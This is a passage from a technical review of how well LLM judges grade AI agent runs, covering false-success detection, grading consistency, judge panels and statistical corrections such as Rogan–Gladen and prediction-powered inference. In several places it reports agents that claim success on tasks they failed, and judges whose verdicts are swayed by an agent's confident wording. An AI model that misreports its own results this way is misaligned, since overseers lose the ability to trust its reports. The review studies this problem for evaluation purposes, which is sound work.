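| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Agent's messages removed | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
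| Task specification added | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

No combination exceeds 0.65, even when the judge receives the list of actions the agent should have taken. Removing the last message helped four of the five judges, but by at most 0.08. Each figure is based on about 200 runs, which gives a margin of error of about 0.08, so it isn't clear that any of these remedies worked.

Advani's explanation is that judges trust confident wording. As evidence, three of the judges gave failure scores that were 0.27 to 0.36 higher on average to runs where the agent admitted it couldn't do the task than to runs with confident claims. But an admission of failure is good evidence of failure, and a judge should use it. And the judges did little better when they saw only the user's requests, the tool calls and the tool outputs. If the agent's closing claim were the main problem, removing it should have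 helped much more. Apparently the judges also struggled to work out from the tool calls whether the final state was right.

*Gaming the Judge* (January 2026) found that verdicts can follow an agent's stated reasoning rather than its actions. But hiding the reasoning can make some judges less accurate. In the phone-agent study by Wang and colleagues, where the judge saw three screenshots per run, adding the agent's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% but made no difference to Qwen2.5-VL-72B's.

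Advani's judges include GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both from 2024, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested newer judges on the same benchmark, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the main one. When the judge was given the tool calls and the user's goal, and its rubric covered whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the task, AUROC was 0.73. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. Without the tool calls and the goal, and with a rubric about how satisfied the customer would feel, AUROC was 0.49. People did no better on the satisfaction question. Three raters scored 150 conversations, and 57.5% of those they rated as satisfying had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample.

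Newer judges may still struggle to detect false successes despite the AUROC of 0.73, because Bodhwani and colleagues compare successes with all failures, including honest ones, which are easier to spot. The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for honest failures and false successes, weighted by each group's share of the failures. If half of the failures were honest and the judge scored 0.86 on those, it would need only 0.60 on the false successes to reach 0.73 overall.

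Advani's alternative to an LLM judge is a small classifier that learns from labelled runs which words and word pairs are typical of false successes. On tasks outside its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, depending on the type of classifier. It seems to pick up more than the phrases that define the label, since training it on everything except the last message lowered AUROC only from 0.934 to 0.924 in an easier test. But it needs labels from the domain where it will be used. When a version was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled runs of each kind from the new domain, one version's AUROC rose to between 0.79 and 0.83.

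The paper's most striking comparison is unfair to the judges. The paper reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. The published precision is 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge. The share of runs that are false successes equals precision times flag rate divided by sensitivity, which gives 7% in the classifier's test and 45% in the judge's. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes. The AUROC figures don't have this flaw, and they still favour the classifier. However, half of the runs the classifier flags at the 10% setting are real successes.

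A second test, on a benchmark of personal-app tasks called AppWorld, adds little evidence. All 200 runs had failed, and the judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task. The AUROC, however, measured how well their answers separated false claims of success from honest admissions of failure. A perfect judge would have answered no every time and scored about 0.5. The best judge, GPT-4o, scored 0.54, which Advani counts as another failure.

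### The error spans several turns

Some errors can't be seen in any single message. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an ordering agent that their company runs for a coffee brand in Singapore. Customers fill a cart over several messages, and the agent must get explicit confirmation before placing the order. An unnamed LLM judge scores each conversation on three criteria: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice, and personalised the service. A separate automatic gate decides whether the conversation passes.

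The team generated test conversations of five to nine customer messages, and reviewers read the full transcripts, including the tool calls. In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems. The automatic system had caught two of them (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the system's gate had flagged none. The test generator is biased towards difficult conversations, so the system might do better on ordinary traffic.

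Zhang and colleagues sort the defects by how much of the conversation a reader must read to see them. A made-up statistic or a reply in the wrong language is visible in one message, and they rate the judge's chance of catching it as medium. An item that the agent adds to the cart without being asked is visible only when the reader compares messages, and they rate the chance of catching such errors as low. They give the lowest rating to errors that require reading the whole conversation. In one example, a customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then says to "just confirm my order". If the agent has lost track of the order by then, the judge almost never catches it. The team assigned these ratings itself and doesn't report a measured detection rate for each class.

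The gate's result is little evidence of what the judge can detect, because the gate doesn't use the judge's scores. It fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, returns nothing or breaks a hard-coded rule. Besides scores, the judge writes free-text notes about suspected bugs. In a set of 220 conversations it wrote 125 such notes, and 114 of them described a problem with the cart or the confirmation step. The rubric has no criterion for either, and 113 of those 114 notes ended up under brand voice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge usually detects these errors but the system then loses that information.

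That conclusion would be stronger if someone had checked the judge's notes against the human labels. In a separate exercise, two annotators independently read 80 test conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Together they flagged 16 different conversations, or 20%, while the judge wrote a note for 57% of its conversations. If the two samples are alike, about two-thirds of the notes were false alarms.

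The team proposes showing the judge how the cart and other state change between messages, adding the missing criteria, and connecting those criteria to the gate. They haven't tested any of these changes. Failing every conversation that had a note would have failed 125 of the 220, probably including many good ones.

### The run is long

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites a large fall in sensitivity on AgentRewardBench's web-agent runs. The underlying analysis divides the runs into three groups by length.

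| Judge | Sensitivity, shortest third | Sensitivity, longest third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.840 | 0.182 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.876 | 0.477 |

AER is an earlier method for judging web agents. Ameur and colleagues took the figures from a prior analysis of the benchmark's public verdicts without rerunning it. They point out that the figures don't show that length is the cause. The judges date from 2024, so the figures are mainly a reason to run the same check on current judges.

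Other factors could produce the same pattern. Harder tasks tend to need more steps, and their results may be harder to grade regardless of run length. The longest group also includes runs that hit the step limit. In some of its successful runs, the agent may have completed the task but never stopped to report it, so the judge had no final answer to read.

Lower sensitivity on long runs means that the judges fail more good runs, which is surprising because one might expect a judge to overlook mistakes in a long transcript and pass too many. Without specificity for the same groups, a reader can't tell whether these judges became stricter on long runs or just less accurate. If specificity rose as much as sensitivity fell, J would stay the same. Either way, an agent that takes more steps to succeed could get a lower score and ranking than it deserves.

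The most obvious remedy is to give the judge better-chosen evidence. GPT-5-mini judged runs better from 16 sharp screenshots than from 192 shrunken ones. Wang and colleagues found the same with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which agreed with the human label on 86.5% of runs when given the 16 screenshots and 82.3% when given the 192. These figures cover runs of all lengths, so they don't show how much the change helps on long runs.

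### Preferences for longer runs and related models

Padding a run with useless steps would isolate the effect of length. *BabelJudge* includes such a test. It takes a correct run, damages a copy in one of nine ways, and asks the judge which is better, once in each order. Eight of the changes introduce an error, such as a wrong argument, a call to a tool that doesn't exist, a missing step or an early end. The ninth repeats steps that add nothing, and the share of padded runs that the judge prefers measures its bias towards length. The design is good, but the published results cover only ordinary texts, not agent runs.

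Advani suggests that judges in the AppWorld test took long sequences of calls as a sign of success. The paper doesn't measure this directly, and the run lengths only partly fit the idea. On the easiest tasks, runs with a false claim of success averaged 23 calls and honest failures 37, so a judge that favoured long runs should have favoured the honest failures. On the hardest tasks, runs with a false claim averaged 51 calls and honest failures 34, which fits the idea.

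There is better evidence that judges favour agents built on models from their own family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored conversations in which agents handled customer complaints. The study standardised the scores before comparing them, because some judges give higher scores overall than others. Each judge most strongly favoured agents from its own family, and all four effects were statistically significant, though GPT-5's was the weakest. The judges also favoured or marked down some of the other families, so a judge unrelated to any of the agents isn't necessarily neutral.

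Bodhwani and colleagues used Claude and GPT models to judge tau2-bench runs, and estimated that judges favoured their own model family by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. When judges from both families scored the same runs, the average scores that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave the 25 agent configurations had a rank correlation of 0.92, so the preference did not change the overall order much. It could still decide the order of two agents with similar scores, or lift a borderline run over a pass mark.

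## Does a judge give the same verdict twice, and do several judges help?

A judge is consistent if it returns the same verdict each time it grades the same run, and accurate if that verdict is right. A judge that reads only the agent's last message will pass the wrong-date ticket run every time, so its verdict on that run is consistent but wrong.

Jia and colleagues' efficiency judge came close to this, with scores that were very stable but mostly didn't match people's. Their logical-consistency judge's scores varied more when it repeated a judgment, but it agreed with people most often.

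Repeating a request is still a useful test, because it needs no human labels. If a judge passes a run and then fails it the next time, one of the verdicts must be wrong.

### Repeating the same request

A language model normally picks each word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely word. Answers can still differ between calls, because tiny rounding differences in the server's arithmetic can change which word is ranked most likely.

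*AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle risky situations, measured how consistently judges grade agent transcripts. Three judges graded each sample three times at temperature 0. The table gives the share of samples that got the same verdict all three times.

| Question | Samples | Opus | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well did the agent recognise the risk? | 82 | 95.1% | 92.7% | 86.6% |
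| What kind of action did it take? | 77 | 94.8% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Was the action safe? | 84 | 98.8% | 94.0% | 97.6% |

Other studies report a flip rate, the share of pairs of verdicts on the same item that disagree. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two chatbots' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each at temperature 0. The average flip rate was 6.4%, but the verdict never changed on 40 of the prompts, and the other ten had a flip rate of 32%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also found flips concentrated in a few items at temperature 1.0, where GPT-4.1-mini and a second judge each had an average flip rate of about 14%.

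Much of this noise averages out in a success rate. A run that passes with probability p has a flip rate of 2p(1 − p) and adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of passes. With N runs and an average flip rate f, the standard deviation of the number of passes across regradings is therefore √(Nf/2). For 100 runs and a flip rate of 6.4%, the standard deviation is 1.8 runs, so a success rate of 40% could easily come out as 38% or 42%. In the Gemini test, the same chatbot won overall in all ten repetitions. Re-run noise matters more when an evaluator needs the verdict on a particular run, or when two agents are nearly tied.

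### Changing the prompt, the rubric or the order

An evaluator who edits a prompt and sees 8% of verdicts change can't attribute the changes to the edit without knowing how many verdicts would have changed anyway. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) therefore reruns each judge three or six times on unchanged items and counts only the flips beyond that baseline. The direction of the flips also matters, because loosening a safety policy should move verdicts only from unsafe to safe.

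The way a judge works through a run can greatly affect its verdicts. In *iOSWorld*, a benchmark of 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) tested two procedures with the same judge model, GPT-5.4 Mini, on 128 runs that people had graded. In the first, the judge graded the whole run at once. In the second, it checked each step in a separate request, and a criterion counted as met if any step seemed to meet it. The judge agreed with people on whether the task was done 89% of the time with the first procedure and 80% with the second. The step-by-step procedure wrongly marked 188 criteria as met, compared with 79 for the whole-run procedure. With up to 50 steps per run, each criterion has up to 50 chances of a false match, and a match still counts if the agent later undoes its work.

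More elaborate prompts don't reliably help either. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, compared five ways of prompting models such as GPT-4.1 to grade essays, biology answers and harmful content. Giving the judge one rubric in one prompt worked best. Splitting the rubric into sub-criteria did worse, and automatic prompt optimisation often fitted the prompt too closely to the synthetic examples used to tune it.

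In pairwise comparisons, the order of the two candidates can decide the verdict. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapped the order of 419 pairs of chatbot answers written to be hard to judge. Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts, and the much more accurate MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7%. Some of these verdicts would probably have changed on a re-run in the same order, which the test did not include. An evaluator can run the judge on both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie.

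### The Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool, also from RAND, that automates such tests. The tool uses a language model to alter graded examples in known ways, lets a person accept, edit or reject each altered version, and then runs the judge.

| Test | Change to the material | What a good judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Label flip | The answer now breaks the rubric | Changes its verdict |
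| Format | Only blank lines, spaces or indentation differ | Keeps its verdict |
| Paraphrase | New wording, same meaning | Keeps its verdict |
| Length | Longer or shorter, same content | Keeps its verdict |
| Repetition | None | Keeps its verdict |
| Graded scale | New answers written for each score level | Gives the intended score |
| Agent transcript | Edited messages make the run break or satisfy the rubric | Follows the edited version |

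The harness scores every test by how often the judge's verdict matches the expected label. In tests where the verdict should stay the same, a judge that gives the same wrong verdict before and after the change therefore gets no credit for consistency. This makes the score on unchanged copies the baseline for the other scores. Measured against it, the results only partly support Dev and colleagues' conclusion that formatting changes do more damage than changes in meaning or wording. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, four judges including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 68% on unchanged copies, 50% to 62% after formatting changes and 72% after paraphrasing. On FORTRESS, a set of security-related requests, they averaged 83% on unchanged copies, 73% to 83% after formatting changes and 58% after paraphrasing, so paraphrasing did more harm. Each test has only about ten to fifteen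 items, so some of these differences may be chance.

The transcript test is the most relevant to agents. One model plans a series of edits to a run, a second makes them one message at a time, and a third keeps a summary so that later messages fit the earlier changes. People had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts that were meant to break the rubric, partly because the editing model's safety training interfered. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 of these 16 correctly and Llama 4 Maverick judged 14 correctly. On 16 transcripts edited to satisfy the rubric, Opus and Llama each got 15 right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 12. Opus apparently missed violations and Gemini reported some that weren't there, but each of these differences is only three transcripts.

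### Replacing the judge model

Providers retire models, so a benchmark that runs for years will have to change its judge. A newer version may be no more accurate than the one it replaces. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of the MiniMax judge, from M2 to M2.7, and found no reliable gain at any step. Changing the judge can also change the verdicts when accuracy stays the same. Two judges that are each right on 85% of runs could disagree on 30% of them, and one judge's errors could be mostly wrong passes while the other's are mostly wrong fails.

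iOSWorld has the clearest evidence on agent runs. The 128 graded runs come from an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, which received screenshots and a text description of the interface. Four people divided the runs among themselves. After validating GPT-5.4 Mini as the benchmark's judge, Jang and colleagues had five other models grade the same runs. The table shows each judge's kappa with the human labels and the share of runs it passed.

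| Judge (June 2026) | κ | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.77 | 39.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 20.3% |

With 128 runs, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the order of the first five is uncertain. GPT-5.4 is clearly worse, although it is the larger version of GPT-5.4 Mini, the benchmark's judge. It wrongly passed one run and wrongly failed 27, while GPT-5.4 Mini wrongly passed six and wrongly failed eight. Replacing GPT-5.4 Mini with GPT-5.4 would have roughly halved the agent's reported success rate on the same runs.

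The error counts imply that people passed 52 of the 128 runs, or 40.6%, although the paper gives 35.2% elsewhere. If 40.6% is right, GPT-5.4 has a sensitivity of 0.48 and a specificity of 0.99, and all six judges were stricter than people. GPT-5.4 would then be an extreme case of a strictness all six share, whereas Jang and colleagues describe its errors as going in the opposite direction from the other judges' errors. The prompt may contribute to this strictness, because it allows a pass only if the goal is "fully and completely achieved", and a larger model may apply that more literally.

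Judges from the agent's own family were no better and no more generous than the others. Claude Opus 4.6 passed fewer of its own runs than any other judge did, except GPT-5.4. In a second check, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash both graded about 510 runs by GPT agents. Gemini passed on average 3 percentage points more of them than GPT-5.4 Mini did, even though it had passed 4 points fewer of the Claude runs. Judges did favour their own families when they scored customer-service conversations, as the previous section described. The iOSWorld rubric lists an average of eight specific things to check per task, which probably leaves less room for a judge's own preferences.

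The benchmark's judge may also be less accurate on other agents. It agreed with the human label on 75% of 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash and 81% of 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini. These samples are small and one person labelled each run, so part of the drop from 89% could be chance.

Before switching judges, an evaluator can grade a fixed set of old runs, ideally ones that people have labelled, with both models and compare the verdicts. This check is worth repeating even if the model's name stays the same, since providers can update the model behind it. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* records the model snapshot and the date for this reason. When its team returned to the judges later, they collected new baseline runs instead of relying on the old ones.

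### Separating the grader's effect from the agent's

Evaluators often check a judge in one study and then use it to compare agents in another. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes doing both at once with a generalised linear model of the factors that may affect a grade. This type of model extends ordinary regression to outcomes such as pass or fail.

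Suppose a judge and a person both grade runs by agents A and B. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a simple version of the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁G + β₂A,

where p is the probability that a grader passes a run. G is +1 if the grader is the judge and −1 if it is the person. A is +1 for agent A and −1 for agent B. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a pass, which can take any value, while p has to stay between 0 and 1.

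- β₀ is the average level across both graders and both agents.
- β₁ is the grader effect. The judge and the person differ by 2β₁, and a negative value means the judge is stricter.
- β₂ is the agent effect, the answer to the research question. The agents differ by 2β₂, and a positive value means A does better.

With β₀ = −0.4, β₁ = −0.3 and β₂ = 0.5, the model gives these pass rates:

| | Person | Judge |
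|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 45% |
| Agent B | 35% | 23% |

The judge is stricter with both agents, but A comes out ahead whoever grades. For scores from 1 to 10, Dubois and colleagues keep the right-hand side and add cut-points that divide its scale into ten bands, one for each score. They fit the model with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each β.

This version assumes the judge is equally strict with both agents. If the judge favours A, some of that bias ends up in β₂ and makes A look better than it is. Adding a term β₃GA lets the gap between judge and person differ by agent, and a positive β₃ means the judge favours A. Dubois and colleagues use terms like this to detect whether a judge prefers models from its own family. When there are many graders, they also estimate an average for people and one for judges, which makes the estimates more stable for graders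 who graded only a few items.

Adding further terms for each item to the model helps explain why graders disagree. In one simulated dataset, the graders mostly agreed on which answers were better but used different parts of the scale, and Krippendorff's alpha was below zero. Alpha rose substantially after the team removed each grader's average strictness from the model's predictions. Correcting for strictness can fix this kind of disagreement, but not random disagreement.

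All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show that the method works when its assumptions hold. The simple model also misses errors that cancel out. A judge with five wrong passes and five wrong fails, like the one in the first section's table, passes as many runs as people do, so its grader effect, β₁, is zero. A grader effect near zero means that the judge is about as strict as people, but it may still pass the wrong runs.

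### Voting

The obvious remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask it several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose a judge is right on a particular run with probability p, and its calls are independent. Two or three of three calls are right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If p is 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so accuracy on that run rises from 80% to 90%. If p is 0.4, it is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so accuracy falls from 40% to 35%. Ameur and colleagues state the general rule that a majority of independent calls moves the accuracy on each run further from one half. On a benchmark where p is 0.8 for half the runs and 0.4 for the other half, overall accuracy would rise only from 60% to 62%.

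Voting always makes the judge more consistent, though. With enough calls, it would almost always give the same wrong verdict on any run of the second kind. Evaluators may mistake the lower flip rate for an improvement in accuracy.

Repeated calls to one model tend to repeat its errors. Yang and colleagues sampled Qwen3-1.7B at temperature 0.7 on the same 419 pairs. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a total gain of about eight pairs. Errors on repeated calls had a correlation of at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 for the MiniMax ones. At 0.94, a judge is almost always right on some pairs and almost always wrong on the rest, so voting changes few results.

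### Why different judges make the same mistakes

Using different models should help if they have different weaknesses. Researchers measure this with the effective number of judges,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. With r = 0, ten judges count as ten. With r = 1, they count as one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

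Newer and more accurate judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark, their average accuracy was 92%, but two of them erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 93.3% of these pairs. On 300 pairs about safety, it was right on 68.0%, below their individual average of 71%.

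Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and go through similar training, which may give them the same blind spots. Some products also share a base model. Judges on a panel usually get the same prompt and evidence too, which can lead them to the same errors. If the booking record is missing from the ticket transcript, changing the models won't recover it. When a reference label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, which looks like a shared error. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly changed the correlation among ten judges (five small open models, each with two prompt styles). Label errors could matter more for the three frontier judges, because any two of them were both wrong on only about 20 of the 400 pairs.

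These studies use short texts, and there is less evidence on agent runs. Ameur and colleagues cite correlations of 0.41 to 0.70 among three judges of web-agent runs, even among runs of similar length with the same human label. However, those judges date from 2024, and two share a base model. In iOSWorld, the five judges other than GPT-5.4 agreed with each other at 0.74 to 0.90 (apparently kappa) and with people at 0.67 to 0.79. The judges' higher agreement with each other could come from shared mistakes, but it could also come from mistakes by the annotators. On the 32 edited transcripts in the RAND test, the best panel of three judges and the best single judge each got 29 right.

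Mixing strong and weak models makes errors less correlated, but it also adds less accurate votes. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five small open ones, the effective number rose to 3.8. On RewardBench, this panel was right on 91.5% of pairs, which was worse than the three frontier judges alone, but it beat them on the safety pairs, with 71.3%. The safest way to choose between a panel and its best member is to compare both against a few human labels from the task at hand.

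### Using disagreement to choose runs for people to read

Disagreement between judges is a good guide to which verdicts people should check. In Kohli's main test of 1,000 items, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 and right on 90.9% of those. The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of all items, so it was right on only 63% of the other 681. A split verdict was therefore about four times as likely to be wrong as a unanimous one.

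Unanimous verdicts still need some checks. About 29 of the panel's 280 errors were in unanimous verdicts, where independent judges with the same error rates would have made almost none. The share of errors in unanimous verdicts may be higher on agent runs, because a gap in the transcript can mislead every judge. An evaluator can read most of the split runs and a random sample of the unanimous ones, then weight each group by its share of all runs, as with the stratified samples described earlier. Without the weights, the oversampled split runs would make the judges look worse than they are.

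Knowing which judge passed a run and which failed it can also save reading time. In iOSWorld, 25 of the 26 runs that GPT-5.4 passed were good, so its passes need little checking. But 27 of the 102 runs it failed were also good. If a more lenient judge passes a run that GPT-5.4 failed, that run should be among the first to be read.

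## What success rate do the verdicts support?

Evaluators usually summarise a set of verdicts by the share of runs that the judge passed. Judging more runs makes this figure steadier, but it doesn't remove a judge's tendency to pass bad runs or fail good ones. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and evaluators have adopted one of their solutions.

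### Why the judged success rate is biased

Let θ be the agent's true success rate, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. A run can get a pass in two ways. Either it succeeds and the judge recognises this, which has probability θq₁, or it fails and the judge passes it anyway, which has probability (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). The expected judged success rate p is the sum of the two:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

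*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. This judge passes 90% of good runs and 30% of bad ones, so p = 0.3 + 0.6θ. The table shows what it would report for four agents.

| True success rate | Good runs passed | Bad runs passed | Judged success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 27% | 36% |
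| 33.3% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 81% | 3% | 84% |

A weak agent produces many bad runs that the judge can wrongly pass and few good runs that it can wrongly fail, so its judged rate is too high. A strong agent's judged rate is too low for the opposite reason. The two kinds of error cancel when (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) = θ(1 − q₁), and solving for θ gives the crossover:

θ = (1 − q₀) / ((1 − q₀) + (1 − q₁)).

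For this judge, the crossover is 0.3/0.4 = 75%.

Other judges have very different crossovers. GPT-5.4, the strictest judge in the iOSWorld test, has a crossover of about 2%, so it would underrate almost any agent. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, the lenient judge in the AgentHorizon test, has a crossover of 92%, so it would overrate almost any agent.

The judge in the first section's 100-run table reported the right success rate because its crossover is 10%, which happened to be the agent's success rate. If the same judge graded an agent that succeeds on 50% of tasks, it would report 28%.

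### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows q₁ and q₀ can solve the formula for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The numerator, p − (1 − q₀), is the judged success rate minus the judged rate of an agent that fails every task. The denominator is Youden's J, the factor by which the judge shrinks true differences in success rate. Here, true rates from 0% to 100% become judged rates from 30% to 90%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges, estimating q₁ and q₀ from a calibration set.

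If the example judge passes 50% of an agent's runs, the corrected success rate is (0.5 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.2/0.6 ≈ 33%.

The formula can give a success rate outside the possible range. If the judge passes only 25% of runs, the result is −8%, which Lee and colleagues' code would report as zero. This judge should pass about 30% of runs even when the agent fails them all, so a result this far below zero suggests that the specificity estimate is wrong for these runs.

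### Why the human labels limit precision

The correction depends on three estimates, each with its own sampling error. The delta method approximates their combined effect by treating the formula as a straight line near the estimate. With n judged runs, m₁ labelled good runs and m₀ labelled bad runs, the variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J².

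For 1,000 judged runs and 100 human labels of each kind, the three terms in the numerator are:

| Source of error | Term | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 verdicts | 0.00025 | 19% |
| 100 labelled bad runs | 0.00093 | 73% |
| 100 labelled good runs | 0.00010 | 8% |

The terms add up to 0.00128. Dividing by J² = 0.36 gives a variance of 0.0036, so the standard error is 0.060 and the 95% interval is 33% ± 12 points.

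The human labels account for four-fifths of the variance. Judging an unlimited number of runs would only reduce the margin from 11.7 to 10.5 points, whereas doubling the number of human labels would reduce it to 9.0.

An interval based on the verdicts alone would be 50% ± 3 points, which is much narrower but doesn't contain the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with agents of 21 different success rates, and such intervals almost never contained the true rate except near the crossover. Their own interval contained it about 95% of the time. It adds one right and one wrong verdict to each group of human labels so that the estimates don't look too certain when the groups are small. It also shifts the centre slightly. In the example, it runs from 21% to 44%.

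The variance also shows which labels are worth paying for. The labelled bad runs add the most error here, because the judge is less reliable on bad runs and the agent produces more of them. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten runs of each kind first, to get rough error rates, and then choosing m₀ and m₁ so that

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)).

With a budget of 200 labels, this means about 127 bad runs and 73 good ones, and the margin falls from 11.7 to 10.9 points. The rule assumes q₀ and q₁ are both close to 1. Minimising the variance directly gives a ratio of about 3 to 1 for this judge, but only reduces the margin to 10.7 points.

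Nobody knows which runs are bad until someone has labelled them. A random sample of 200 runs from this agent would contain about 133 bad runs and 67 good ones, and its margin would be 10.8 points, so choosing how many of each to label gains almost nothing here. The choice matters more when either kind of run is rare. An evaluator can then use the verdicts to find likely examples of the rare kind, but the error rates will be wrong unless they weight the labels as described earlier for stratified samples.

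### Prediction-powered inference

If people label a random 200 of an agent's 1,200 completed runs, the share of successes among those 200 also directly estimates the agent's success rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't use this estimate, but prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, starts from it.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 72 | 8 | 80 |
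| People fail | 36 | 84 | 120 |
| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

The judge has the same error rates as before, and it passes 500 of the 1,000 unlabelled runs.

1. The human labels alone give a success rate of 80/200 = 40%.
2. The judge passed 54% of the labelled runs and 50% of the others. The labelled sample therefore probably contains slightly more good runs than the rest.
3. PPI adds the whole difference to the human figure: 40% + (50% − 54%) = 36%.

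If the labelled runs are a random sample, the judge's leniency raises both pass rates by the same amount on average, so it doesn't bias the result. This holds however bad the judge is.

PPI treats a 4-point gap in judged success as a 4-point gap in true success, which is too much for an imperfect judge. PPI++ multiplies the gap by a weight λ:

θ = human mean + λ × (judged rate on unlabelled runs − judged rate on labelled runs).

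The evaluator chooses λ based on how well the judge's verdicts predict people's. People passed 67% of the runs that the judge passed (72/108) and 9% of the runs that it failed (8/92), a difference of about 0.58. PPI++ multiplies this difference by n/(n + m), here 1,000/1,200, because the judged rate on the unlabelled runs also has sampling error. That gives λ = 0.48 and a success rate of 40% − 0.48 × 4 = 38.1%.

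A simple average gives the same number. If each of the 1,200 runs gets a credit of 0.67 when the judge passed it and 0.09 when it didn't, the mean credit is 38.1%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, an evaluator with a large random sample can't do better than this without other information about the runs or the judge.

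*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction is also the PPI++ formula, with λ = 1/J. All four ways of using the labels therefore differ only in how much weight they give the 4-point gap.

| Method | λ | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 40.0% | ± 6.8 |
| PPI++ | 0.48 | 38.1% | ± 5.7 |
| PPI | 1 | 36.0% | ± 6.9 |
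| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 33.3% | ± 11.1 |

Only PPI++ improves on the human labels alone, and only slightly. Without a judge, the evaluator would need about 280 human labels to match its margin of 5.7 points, so the 1,000 verdicts add as much precision as roughly 80 more labels. Even an unlimited number of verdicts from this judge would add only as much as about 107.

### Choosing between the two methods

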